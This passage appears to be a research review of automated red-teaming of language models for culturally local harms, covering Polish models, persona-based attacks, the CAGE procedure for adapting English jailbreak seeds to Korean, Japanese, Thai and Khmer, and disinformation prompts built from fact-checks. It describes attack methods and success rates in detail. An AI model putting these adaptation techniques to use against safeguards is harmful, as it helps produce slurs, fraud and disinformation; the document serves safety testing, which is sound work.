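Attacks succeeded most often against the two Bielik models, so training a model for Polish did not by itself make it safe in Polish. Part of the gap may come from the judge, Llama Guard, which sometimes marked Bielik's answers as unsafe even when they included a disclaimer. The PLLuM models, which had further training on Polish text and adversarial prompts, resisted nearly every attack but refused more harmless questions. Krasnodębska and colleagues suggest that the other models may be more permissive in Polish than in English, but their experiment can't confirm this because it had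 no English version for comparison.

In a manual check, a reviewer read 473 of the harmful prompts and found that 90% were well formed but only 43.4% had the intended style. Styles based on misspellings and uncommon dialects failed most often. A prompt's label in the grid is therefore weak evidence of its content, and an attacker instructed to write in Kashubian may fill that cell with standard Polish. Labels on an axis of places could be wrong in the same way.

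The reviewer's categories mostly matched those in the instructions but often differed from Llama Guard's. This makes the filter a problem for local harms, because if Llama Guard does not classify a prompt about a Polish fraud as unsafe, the script removes it before it reaches any target. *PL-Guard* (2025) addressed the classifier problem by training and testing safety classifiers for Polish.

### Searches that learn their own dimensions

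The search could learn the axes itself, so that nobody needs to choose them. Robotics researchers have done this with an algorithm called AURORA, described in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021). An encoder compresses the robots' sensor data into a few numbers that serve as the axes. As *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) explains, AURORA alternates between searching with the current axes and retraining the encoder on what the search has found. After each retraining, it recalculates the position of every stored solution.

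Learning the dimensions from data can work well. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that AURORA performed almost as well as MAP-Elites on simulated control tasks. In principle, an encoder trained on prompts and responses could find a dimension that no developer had considered.

Compression can miss rare harms because it keeps the differences that account for most of the variation in the data. A yes-or-no feature that applies to a share q of the prompts has a variance of q(1 − q). If half the prompts use role play, the variance of that feature is 0.25. If one in 10,000 mentions jeonse, the variance is about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller. Principal component analysis, one of the compression methods AURORA can use, would probably drop the rare feature if it could keep only ten dimensions. Retraining might correct this once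 the archive held more prompts about Korean housing, but the search would first have to find and keep them. So learned axes can still inherit the prior of the model that wrote the prompts.

Shelar and Desell (2026) ran a closer test, without a grid, in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. Their algorithm groups similar prompts into "species" and uses the groups to decide which prompts to combine or rewrite next. They compared two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and the other on a model that estimates whether each of two texts implies the other. They also compared two ways of forming groups, and ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run.

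The measure of similarity changed the groups considerably. Embeddings mostly kept prompts on the same topic together. With the other measure, one of the grouping methods put prompts on different topics into a few large species. That method links prompts in chains, so insults about race and caste could end up in the same species because each was similar to an insult about nationality, even if they were not similar to each other. With every combination of measure and grouping method, the highest-scoring prompts became less diverse as the search went on, and having more species did not reliably prevent this.

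Shelar and Desell still chose the similarity measures, took 50 starting prompts from existing datasets, and scored responses on one category of OpenAI's moderation tool. Dropping the grid removed the named axes but moved the assumptions into components that are harder to inspect. A tester can see that Korea is missing from an axis labelled "country", but a learned axis is a column of numbers with no labels to identify what is missing.

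A language model could instead propose axes in words, which would keep them readable. In AART, people still chose the dimensions, and the model only listed their values. Its list of dangerous activities was uneven, with entries for circuses, horse racing and landfills but none for rental fraud. Zhou and colleagues had a model write seed prompts from the names of 314 existing categories. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes people on the red team helping to define new categories when a model gains an unfamiliar ability, such as greater persuasiveness.

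Still, a capable model asked how harms vary would probably propose country, law or language at least sometimes. Researchers could easily check this by giving several models the same open request many times and counting how often these dimensions appear. If they appear regularly, the claim that people must supply them is false. The wording would matter, because a prompt that mentions users around the world supplies part of the answer.

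Testing whether the search then finds local harms is a separate task that takes more resources. Researchers could run the same attacker, with the same number of attempts each time, using a standard grid, learned axes, axes proposed by a model, and axes chosen by people from the places concerned. Reviewers from those places would read the results without knowing which version produced them, and count distinct local harms instead of filled cells. They would also need to read a sample of discarded prompts, because the search may have replaced a local harm with a more familiar one. If model-proposed axes found as many local harms as those chosen by local people, developers could automate the choice of dimensions, though the reviewers would still have decided what counted as a harm.

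## What language models write when asked for varied attacks

The weak claim is that attacker models rarely write about local harms unless someone tells them to. Researchers can test this by counting the places and local harms mentioned in attack prompts, but few have. Most measurements come from stories, survey answers and images. These are indirect evidence because they show which settings and values a model tends towards, but not what it would write after training that rewards successful or unfamiliar attacks.

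### Attacks written in character

A model can vary its attacks by writing as a particular person, described in a short profile called a persona. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts from HarmBench as if it were a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother or a yoga instructor. In other versions, it invented a persona to suit each prompt. Each version produced 2,000 prompts. GPT-4o was also the target and the judge.

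Adding personas to RainbowPlus raised the attack success rate from 11% to between 13% and 28%, depending on the persona. The historical revisionist persona had the highest success rate, but its prompts shared more words with one another than the ordinary RainbowPlus prompts did. Personas based on invented everyday users produced the most varied wording, with a success rate of 15%.

Varied wording reveals little about where prompts are set, but the researchers also listed the terms that best distinguished successful prompts from failed ones. For the stay-at-home mother, these included "prohibition era", "1920s" and "great depression". RainbowPlus has an attack style that sets requests in the past, and GPT-4o seems to have often chosen the period when the United States banned alcohol. The lists don't show how often each term appeared, and GPT-4o may also have written about other countries'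 histories in prompts that failed.

The experiment could not show what GPT-4o writes without cultural cues, because the form for inventing everyday users had American categories. It asked for a state, whether the person was of Hispanic origin, and whether they were a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. The two everyday personas the researchers wrote by hand lived in Texas and Pennsylvania. A novelty reward might lead such an attacker to make only small changes, such as moving from the 1920s to the 1930s.

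Letting the model write more of the persona may not help. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that personas that models generated from personality-test answers alone were disproportionately young, educated, white and Western. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that opinions simulated with personas became more skewed as models wrote more of the personas' details.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their personas can be "fairly stereotypical". One persona they wrote themselves was a calm, patient yoga instructor of Japanese ethnicity who is fond of natural remedies, so stereotypes can also come from people. In a follow-up with the same name, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had 11 industry practitioners write their own personas and edit the resulting attacks. The practitioners found the model's suggestions useful for thinking of new directions, even when they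 did not follow them closely.

### Places named before and after expansion

The most direct count of places comes from *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. The work started with 1,000 prompts from an international online challenge, which people had written to look harmless but produce unsafe images. Four language models expanded each prompt using seven attack strategies, including swapping place names and varying the people described, to produce 27,650 new prompts.

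For comparison, the models also worked from the human prompts alone and from the strategies alone. A program picked out the geographical names in each set. The researchers also calculated entropy, which is higher when a set names more places and mentions them more evenly. The last column below converts entropy into the number of equally common places that would give the same score.

| Source of prompts | Different places | Entropy (bits) | Equally common places |
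|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58 | 5.28 | 39 |
| Models with human prompts only | 186 | 6.34 | 81 |
| Models with strategies only | 130 | 5.99 | 64 |
| Models with both | 535 | 7.48 | 179 |

The rise from 58 places to 535 overstates the gain in variety, because the expanded set was almost 28 times as large and a larger set will usually mention more places. The measure of variety in the last column rose less than fivefold, because many of the 535 places appeared rarely.

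A fairer comparison is between the 1,000 human prompts and the 1,050 that models wrote from strategies alone. The models named more than twice as many places, although they had been told to vary geography in a seventh of their prompts, and the researchers had selected a varied subset. The models also named 186 places when they were given only the human prompts. If that set was of similar size, this is evidence against a simple version of the weak claim, in which a model without instructions about place names only a handful of countries. It also shows that people don't automatically produce more geographical variety than models.

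However, a new place name does not make a known harm specific to that place, and the three image classifiers did not test whether an image would be harmful there. Two mainly detected nudity and sexual content, and the third detected inappropriate images more generally. After expansion, the success rate fell from 41% to 31% on one sexual-content classifier, rose from 15% to 36% on the other, and fell from 18% to 12% on the general classifier.

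Quaye and colleagues warn that some expanded prompts may rely on stereotypes, and that the models could repeat the biases of a narrow set of human prompts. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected prompts from people in Ghana, Nigeria and India. They similarly write that synthetic prompts can reveal culturally specific harms but often lack the variety of real language use.

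### Where models set their stories

Stories better show which places a model chooses when nobody specifies one. *StereoTales* (2026) extracted the main character's region of origin from stories by 23 models. In the stories written in response to English prompts, 37.4% of the main characters whose region could be identified came from Latin America and 33.3% from North America. Only 4.2% came from Europe, 3.4% from sub-Saharan Africa and 2.5% from East Asia.

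"Western" is therefore a poor description of this default, since Europeans were nearly as rare as Africans. The paper suggests that the large Latin American share may come from training meant to represent Americans of Latin American origin. If so, the default is closer to the US population than to the West as a whole. The default may also depend on the model and the request. Writers interviewed for *Fabula* (2026), a project on AI storytelling tools, said they got white, middle-class characters when they gave no description.

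The language of the prompt also changed the setting. Hindi prompts mostly produced South Asian characters, Arabic prompts Middle Eastern ones, and Chinese prompts East Asian ones. An instruction in Korean might therefore lead an attacker model to Korean settings even if it doesn't name the country. But in an earlier study, models writing in Arabic often chose Western names and settings, according to *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, a review of research on culture and language models by Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025).

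A share of 2.5% is far higher than the one-in-a-million chance used earlier for a prompt about jeonse. Suppose an attacker set 2.5% of its fraud prompts in East Asia, a fifth of those in Korea, and 5% of the Korean ones in rental housing. If half of the rental prompts concerned jeonse, it would come up about once in 8,000 fraud prompts, and a large automated search could easily find it. Only the 2.5% comes from data, but the calculation shows that a model can favour American settings and still reach a local harm by chance.

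The real frequency is probably lower, because a request for a phishing email doesn't need a setting, whereas a story needs a character from somewhere. In the Google experiment by Radharapu and colleagues, hardly any prompts from the method without region instructions named a region. Attackers may therefore default to no stated setting more often than to an American one. A target could still fill in American details when it answers such a prompt, and the test would then provide little information about other countries.

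### How alike different models' answers are

A red team might use several models so that its attacks don't all reflect one model's prior. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models in *Artificial Hivemind* and concluded that this may add less variety than expected. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, then compared the answers' embeddings using a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

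In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute what these scores mean. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so this overlap does not explain all of the similarity. But the original study had no human answers for comparison,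 and people given the same request might also repeat one another.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The other comparisons included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and 23 that each appeared fewer than seven times. Much of this variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% compared time to a river. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety as measured by embeddings.

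Rare answers matter for red-teaming because training can reinforce them once they appear. The metaphor results suggest asking for a list of attacks instead of one, which takes almost no extra effort. But both studies used harmless requests, and neither counted cultural settings. Comparing time to a river, for example, is repetitive but not especially Western. The studies are good evidence that models from different companies can give the same answer most often, but they provide only weak evidence about which local harms all the models would miss.

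### Values and writing suggestions

Survey answers measure cultural lean more directly. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an evaluation that compared five GPT models' answers to international surveys of values with people's answers. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the later models, naming a nationality in the prompt improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries.

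The lean may also vary with the developer. Plum and colleagues describe a comparison of Chinese and American models in which each group partly reflected the values of its country of origin. However, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) argues that such surveys are an unreliable way to measure a model's values, and that models fail to take on specific cultural perspectives even with carefully optimised prompts.

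These results apply more to judges than to attackers. A model that answers questions about religion and family like an average Swede could still write a convincing request for help with jeonse fraud, because that requires knowledge more than values. A judge has to decide whether an answer is offensive or dangerous, and its values directly affect that decision. Some researchers have therefore tried giving judges a cultural persona. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test for image models, uses such personas because recruiting annotators from each culture is expensive, but calls them "an imperfect proxy for genuine cultural perspectives."

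Models can also influence what people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 participants from India and the United States completed writing tasks related to their own cultures, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians, and led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style. In one illustration, the model suggests Sylvester Stallone as the answer to a question about a favourite celebrity.

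Gaikwad uses this experiment to argue that models serve non-Western users worse outside safety tests too. The experiment is only indirect evidence about automated attackers, because it measured how people respond to suggestions, and an automated attacker has no Indian co-author whose style could change. But it applies quite closely to teams in which people and models write attacks together. A tester in Mumbai who accepts a model's rewording might lose the local detail that made the prompt worth testing.

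*CulturalTeaming* (2024), an early system of this kind, recruited 45 people for one-hour workshops. They wrote 252 questions about 34 cultures, meant to expose gaps in models' cultural knowledge, using either a tool that only checked their questions or a version that gave them further help from a model. The questions tested factual knowledge, not harmful behaviour, but the same division of work could be used to test for local harms. Comparing the questions from the two versions would show whether the extra help made them more alike.

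### What a country name adds

If the weak claim is right, naming a country in the instructions should make local harms much easier to find. But it might just produce the same attack with different local details. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Vijay and Diaz, 2026) illustrates the problem with two versions of a story about honesty. In one, Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice, and in the other, Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore after cricket practice. Both receive too much change and return it, and nothing in the plot depends on India. An attacker that worked this way would write culturally adapted prompts but find few local harms.

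The added details can also be stereotypes. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined English-language stories by GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries, and found that they were similar to one another and stereotyped cultures. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models given demographic personas often stereotyped marginalised groups. Words such as "petite" and "delicate" were characteristic of the text about Asian women. The wording of the persona significantly affected the stereotyping, so a tester could reduce it without changing the model.

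People from a place are better than a word count at spotting errors about it. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues asked South Asian participants how text-to-image models depicted their cultures, and concluded that the models could reproduce an outsider's view of the region. Rastogi and colleagues summarise the focus groups' complaints as being that the models erased some cultures and amplified familiar clichés. The study covered image models that are now old, but an attacker model could make a similar mistake. Asked for harms in India, it might write repeatedly about those best known abroad and miss a fraud covered only in a regional newspaper.

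In *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 regions of India marked cultural errors in stories that six models wrote in English and 13 Indian languages. Every model made errors, most consistently about food, social practices and social norms. Errors were more common in stories in Indian languages and in stories about lesser-known regions. Writing in a local language may therefore result in a story set in the right country but with less accurate details.

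The researchers then turned the errors into factual questions, and the models answered them with surprisingly high accuracy. The models had often made mistakes about customs they could describe correctly when asked. For an attacker, this supports the weak claim over the strong one, because the model had the information but did not use it. It also suggests asking the model for facts about Korean housing before asking for an attack, although nobody has shown that this produces better attacks.

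Models sometimes lack the facts. CulturalBench, a larger set of questions that grew out of *CulturalTeaming*, covers 45 regions. According to Plum and colleagues, people answered about 92% correctly, while leading GPT-4-generation models scored roughly 30% to 60% on the hardest version. More recent models may do better, at least on broad differences between countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with survey data from 40 countries. It concludes that models represent national values accurately but are unreliable on how those values change over time.

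That weakness could matter for frauds and slang, which may change faster than values. Supplying current local documents, as Cuevas and colleagues did with fact-checks, avoids relying on what the model learned in training. Naming the country alone may not improve even an ordinary answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), it did not improve automated scores for meaning across 14 cultural cases and five models, but this is weak evidence because each combination was sampled only once.

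A red team can ask for more than a country name. Under the scoring rules used by Choi and colleagues, attack prompts had to name specific local organisations or platforms and sound as if a native speaker had written them. Any prompt with a placeholder instead of a real name got the lowest score for specificity. These rules discourage vague prompts and simple translations, but none of the five criteria covers factual accuracy, so a fluent prompt that misdescribes Korean lease law could still score well.

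Prompts about safety or prevention also scored low on effectiveness under the rules, because the benchmark was meant for clearly malicious requests. An honest tenant's question about whether a jeonse contract is safe would score badly, even if its local details were accurate.

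## Experiments comparing translated attacks with locally grounded ones

A prompt that names a Korean bank and a district of Seoul may still expose nothing that a translated English prompt would have missed, so researchers have to run both kinds of prompt against the same targets to find out whether local content matters. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this for Korean in *CAGE*, and two of them later repeated the comparison in four languages. A separate experiment on disinformation in India and the United States used no translated prompts but tested what an attacker model can do with local source material.

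### Turning an English prompt into a Korean one

CAGE, short for Culturally Adaptive Generation, is a procedure for converting prompts from English safety tests into prompts set in another country:

1. Collect seed prompts. Kim and colleagues took theirs from six English datasets, including AIR-Bench and HEx-PHI, and sorted them into 12 harm categories with 53 narrower types. Several language models assigned the types, and the researchers kept only the prompts on which all the models agreed.
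2. Replace the details with slots. A model rewrites each prompt to include everything its category requires, such as an action and a target, and then swaps those details for labelled blanks.
3. Fill the slots. A model receives the sentence with its blanks, some Korean source material and three or four worked examples, and writes a new prompt in Korean.

For crimes and privacy violations, a script takes article titles from Korean statutes, matches them to harm categories and retrieves related court decisions. For insults and prejudice, it searches news portals and online forums, picks out keywords from the posts with the most views and comments, and uses them to search again. Collecting and labelling about 500 items for one category takes around five minutes, and a quick check removes advertisements and other clutter. People chose the sources and prepared the examples, but models wrote the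 8,161 prompts in the finished Korean benchmark, KorSET.

The slots preserve the form of a request better than its content. One seed asked how to smuggle drugs across the US-Mexico border. Given an article of the Korean Criminal Act on contaminating drinking water as source material, the model turned this seed into a question about secretly contaminating a fountain at an apartment complex in Busan. The setting became Korean, but the crime changed too, and it is still a known harm because recognising it requires no knowledge of Korea.

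Another seed asked which part of the world was best known for corruption. Given the worked examples and a news story about someone who had "liked" an offensive post, the model wrote a question around a derogatory name for people from Korea's Jeolla region. This harm is local, since a judge has to know the slur to recognize it. Without the examples, the model turned the same story into a bland question about policies to reduce regional prejudice.

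Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the prompts for cultural specificity from 0 to 3. A prompt gets 1 point if its Korean details could be swapped for another country's without changing the scenario, and 2 if it concerns a uniquely Korean problem, such as jeonse fraud. CAGE's prompts averaged 2.35 for bias and hate but only 0.95 for discrimination and 0.84 for financial, legal and medical advice. The benchmark therefore mixes harms specific to Korea with general harms in a Korean setting, and its overall success rate does not separate the two.

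### Success rates in Korean

Kim and colleagues compared CAGE with three other ways of making Korean prompts, using 1,200 prompts for each. The first was direct translation of the rewritten English prompts from step 2. In the second, GPT-4.1 adapted the same English prompts to Korea using worked examples and its own knowledge, without source material. In the third, the researchers wrote fixed templates and filled them with Korean names and places they had selected by hand.

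The researchers tested the prompts on four small open models. They sent the prompts as written and also used two automated attack methods, AutoDAN and TAP, to look for more effective versions. The table gives the average attack success rate across the four models.

| Source of the Korean prompts | Sent as written | With AutoDAN | With TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 17.3% | 27.8% | 28.3% |
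| GPT-4.1's own knowledge | 19.7% | 30.7% | 24.5% |
| Templates | 17.9% | 32.3% | 17.5% |
| CAGE | 28.1% | 37.5% | 34.1% |

CAGE had the highest success rate in all 12 combinations of target and attack method. For prompts sent as written, its largest lead over translation was against Llama 3.1 8B, where its success rate was 43.8%, compared with 28.2% for translation.

The second row best shows what an attacker can do alone. Averaged over all 12 combinations, GPT-4.1's adaptations succeeded 25.0% of the time, compared with 24.5% for translation and 33.2% for CAGE. Asking a model to localise the prompts added only half a point to the success rate, and giving a model Korean documents added about eight more.

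GPT-4.1 may have lacked enough knowledge of Korea to close that gap, or it may have had enough and still written vague prompts, like the models in *TALES* that made mistakes about customs they could describe when asked. Kim and colleagues scored cultural specificity only for the translated and CAGE prompts, so their results don't show whether GPT-4.1 ever came up with jeonse fraud. They also don't name the model that wrote CAGE's prompts. If it was a better writer than GPT-4.1, part of the gap comes from the choice of model rather than the documents.

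Grounding prompts in local documents did not always help. Against EXAONE 3.5, a model LG built with a focus on Korean, GPT-4.1's adaptations succeeded in about 18% of requests for private or confidential information, compared with about 7% for CAGE's prompts.

### Separating detail, language and culture

A detailed request might succeed more often than a vague one wherever it is set. To check this, Kim and colleagues made four sets of 600 prompts from the same seeds. Two were in English, one general and one with detailed American or other Western settings. The other two were in Korean, one that a model had adapted without source material and one from CAGE. These are the results for prompts sent as written:

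| Target model | English, general | English, detailed | Korean, general | Korean, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7% | 8.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 13.6% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 23.1% |

Adding detail made attacks on Llama less successful in English and more successful in Korean. Kim and colleagues suggest that Llama detected the danger in a detailed American scenario but not in a detailed Korean one. They conclude that gaps in cultural knowledge, rather than detail, are the main cause of the higher success rates.

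The Llama results are evidence against detail being the whole explanation. But detail also raised the success rate against the other two models in English, so it may explain part of the gain for them. Comparing detailed English prompts with detailed Korean ones also changes the language along with the culture. Llama failed on 16.7% of the general English prompts and on 28.2% of the direct translations into Korean, which had no Korean setting. This suggests some of its weakness comes from the language.

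Testing Llama on detailed prompts about the United States, written in Korean, would show whether its failures on CAGE's prompts come from its safety training in Korean or its knowledge of Korea. If it failed as often on these prompts as on CAGE's, the problem would be its safety training in Korean. EXAONE's similar results in both languages don't settle the question, because a company that trains a model on Korean text probably also gives it more safety training in Korean.

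### Khmer, Japanese and Thai

Kim and colleagues also tried CAGE in Khmer, Cambodia's main language, which has far fewer digital archives than Korean. A language model searched for Khmer news articles, legal documents and forums, and a native speaker checked that the sources were credible and relevant. The resulting 600 prompts succeeded more often than direct translations in every harm category against two versions of Google's Gemma 3. Averaged equally over the 12 categories, the success rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on the smaller version and from 7.0% to 18.8% on the larger one. Each category had only about 50 prompts, so the figures for single categories are rough.

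*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) applied the same procedure to Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. For each language, the study used 500 translated prompts and 500 adapted ones, both made from the same English seeds. Experts on each language and culture collected news, legal information and forum posts, and later reviewed the adapted prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both sets, so differences between them can't be due to different writers. GPT-4.1 judged the responses of four open models.

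| Language | Translated | Adapted | Difference (points) | Range across the four targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 | +2.8 to +14.8 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 | +5.2 to +11.0 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 | +9.1 to +18.2 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 | +2.6 to +18.6 |

Adapted prompts succeeded more often in all 16 combinations of language and target, by 9.3 percentage points on average. Choi, Lim and Kim give no confidence intervals. For two independent sets of 500 prompts with success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. The 16 results are also not independent, because all four targets answered the same prompts. Even so, sampling error is unlikely to explain an average gain this large in every language.

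The adapted prompts also did better in 44 of the 48 combinations of harm category and language. The exceptions were misinformation in Korean (−15.5 points), illegal activities in Khmer (−9.2), confidential information about organisations in Korean (−3.0) and illegal activities in Japanese (−1.5). Each set averages about 42 prompts per category, so the last two differences could easily be due to chance, but the first is harder to explain that way.

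Choi, Lim and Kim do not explain the Korean misinformation result, but adaptation may have made some of the requests milder. In an example from the original CAGE paper, a seed about the atomic bombing of Japan became the question of whether it was fair to say that a Korean broadcaster's manipulated coverage had influenced public opinion. A target could give a balanced answer without spreading anything false. Whatever the cause, a developer who replaced all translated prompts with adapted ones would have found fewer failures in this category.

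Adaptation may also have improved the prompts in ways unrelated to culture. The translated prompts came straight from the English seeds, while the adapted ones went through the step that adds missing elements. GPT-4.1 scored how well each prompt was designed to draw out its category of harm, on a scale from 0 to 5. Translated Japanese prompts scored 0.56 for toxic language and 1.43 for sexual content, compared with 4.25 and 4.83 for the adapted ones. These two categories had the lowest scores among the translated Japanese prompts and the largest gains in success, at 14.1 and 20.0 points, which is expected because a translated prompt that hardly asks for anything harmful will fail more often.

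This cannot fully explain the gains, because the translated Korean and Khmer prompts already scored above 4 on average, and adaptation still raised success in those languages by about nine points. But it does mean that the study fails to isolate the effect of cultural context, which its design was meant to do. The gains also do not closely follow cultural depth, which was scored from 0 to 3. The adapted Khmer prompts had the highest average depth (2.51) and the Thai ones the lowest (1.40), yet the gain was larger in Thai. Four languages are too few to establish a pattern.

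The choice of language sometimes mattered much more than adaptation. EXAONE failed on 25.4% of the translated prompts in Korean and 68.2% of those in Khmer. Adapting the Khmer prompts raised its failure rate by only 2.6 points. For that model, a tester with a small budget would learn more from translating an existing test into Khmer than from writing a better Korean one. Gemma 3 failed on 15.6% of the translated Khmer prompts but 34.2% of the adapted ones, so a translated test alone would have made it look much safer.

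All the targets in these comparisons were open models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, most of them released in 2024. Neither team compared translated and adapted prompts on a large commercial model, so the size of the gap for current leading systems is unknown.

### Disinformation from local fact-checks

*Anecdoctoring*, by Cuevas and colleagues, started from fact-checkers' articles instead of English test prompts. The researchers collected 9,815 articles, published between 2022 and 2024, about false claims in the United States and India. The American articles were in English and Spanish, and the Indian ones in English and Hindi. An algorithm grouped related claims into 501 narratives. GPT-4o reduced each narrative to a knowledge graph, a list of the people, places and events involved and the connections between them, and then used the graph to write instructions for a misleading tweet.

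The researchers compared the five people who appeared most often in the graphs for each combination of language and country. The lists for India and the United States had nobody in common, while the lists for two languages in the same country overlapped strongly. American prompts translated directly into Hindi would therefore mostly name the wrong people. The Indian prompts in English also had more in common with the Hindi ones than with the American ones, which shows that place can matter more than language.

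Despite these differences, the two GPT targets failed at similar rates everywhere.

| Target model | English, US | Spanish, US | English, India | Hindi, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.4% | 97.3% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.6% | 55.4% | 85.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.4% | 17.6% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

When nearly every attack succeeds, equal success rates across languages do not show that a model protects equally well in each language. Cuevas and colleagues suggest that differences between languages might emerge only once a model has stronger defences, and one variation of their experiment supports this. When they asked for a news headline instead of a tweet, Llama 3.1 8B, the best defended of the four models, complied with 7.3% of the American English requests and 71.7% of the Hindi ones.

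The refusals also differed by country, even where the totals were similar. Models often refused requests about public health in both countries. For India, they mostly refused narratives about religious conflict and prominent politicians. For the United States, they refused some narratives about foreign wars and defamatory claims about public figures. A developer who saw only the percentages would not know which local conflicts the model's safeguards covered.

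Attacks also succeeded more often when they used more local material. Against GPT-4o, attacks built from a single false claim succeeded 69.0% of the time on average, compared with 86.1% for attacks using all the claims in a narrative and 89.6% for attacks using a knowledge graph. These rates do not describe an attacker's unfiltered output, because the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite any attack that their judge rated as not harmful enough, and then read them all. GPT-4o was both the attack writer and one of the targets, but success rates were fairly stable when Llama wrote the attacks instead.

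The experiment included no translated prompts, so it can't show how much worse they would have done. The source material also came from professional fact-checkers who knew each country. Such data exists for more than 70 countries, but it leaves out false stories that no fact-checker has covered.

### What the attackers could and could not do alone

Automated red-teaming can expose local harms, at least those that someone has documented. In these experiments, ordinary language models wrote effective prompts about Korean slurs, Cambodian security threats and Indian politics once they had local documents to work from. The target models gave harmful answers, and automated judges recognised many of them.

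These experiments less directly support the weak claim, that an attacker rarely gets to local harms unless someone directs it there. In each experiment, people chose the country and arranged the supply of local material before any local attack appeared. The translated prompts had average scores for cultural depth between 0.04 and 0.42 out of 3, which shows how little of that material the English tests contain.

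None of the experiments measured how often an attacker would bring up local harms unprompted. Giving the attacker a Korean statute or a set of Indian fact-checks largely settles whether it will raise them, so the success rate depends on whether the target responds harmfully and the judge notices. A nine-point gain is evidence that local attacks are worth making, but it would be the same whether an undirected attacker wrote one in every hundred prompts or one in every million.

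The CAGE experiment in which GPT-4.1 adapted prompts comes closest to testing what a model can do without outside material. But GPT-4.1 was given an English prompt and told to set it in Korea, so it had no chance to propose a harm of its own. The four-language study did not repeat this test, so there is no comparable result for Japanese, Thai or Khmer.

A more complete experiment would use one writing model throughout and vary only the help it gets:

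- no mention of any country
- the name of the country
- the name of the country and an instruction to list relevant laws, customs and recent frauds before writing
- the same instruction with web search
- documents chosen by people from the country

Native speakers would then count the successful attacks and the distinct local harms in each set. If web search did as well as the chosen documents, the work left for local people would mostly be checking. The Khmer prompts give some reason to expect this, because a model found the sources and a native speaker approved them. But no version skipped the approval, so nobody knows how many bad sources the speaker caught.

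### Inherited categories and an uncertain judge

CAGE changes the setting of a test but doesn't add new kinds of harm. Kim and colleagues took their categories from earlier English benchmarks and defined the slots using OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies and more than 100 seed prompts per category. The script that collects Korean news sorts it into the same categories. If the news reported a kind of harm that no category covered, the script would either put it in the nearest one or leave it unclassified.

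The list does cover the honest tenant with the fraudulent lease, because one category is irresponsible financial, legal or medical advice. *Korean Culture into LLM Alignment*, a follow-up that reuses CAGE's categories to train models, gives each category a guideline for what a good answer should include under Korean law and social norms, as well as what it must avoid. These guidelines may help a judge tell a false reassurance from a sound warning.

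The scores also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Kim and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each harm category and had GPT-4.1 apply them. GPT-4.1 marked 48.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified misinformation prompts as harmful under these criteria, but 2.6% of the same responses under HarmBench's criteria.

Three native Korean speakers checked a sample, and their verdicts matched GPT-4.1's an average of 72% of the time with the new criteria and 55% with HarmBench's. The new criteria therefore worked better, but GPT-4.1 was still well short of a human judge, since two of the speakers agreed with each other 89% of the time. Kim and colleagues describe the sample as 300 question-and-answer pairs, but the percentages fit a smaller number, such as 65. One of them is 75.38%, which matches 49 out of 65 but no whole number out of 300.

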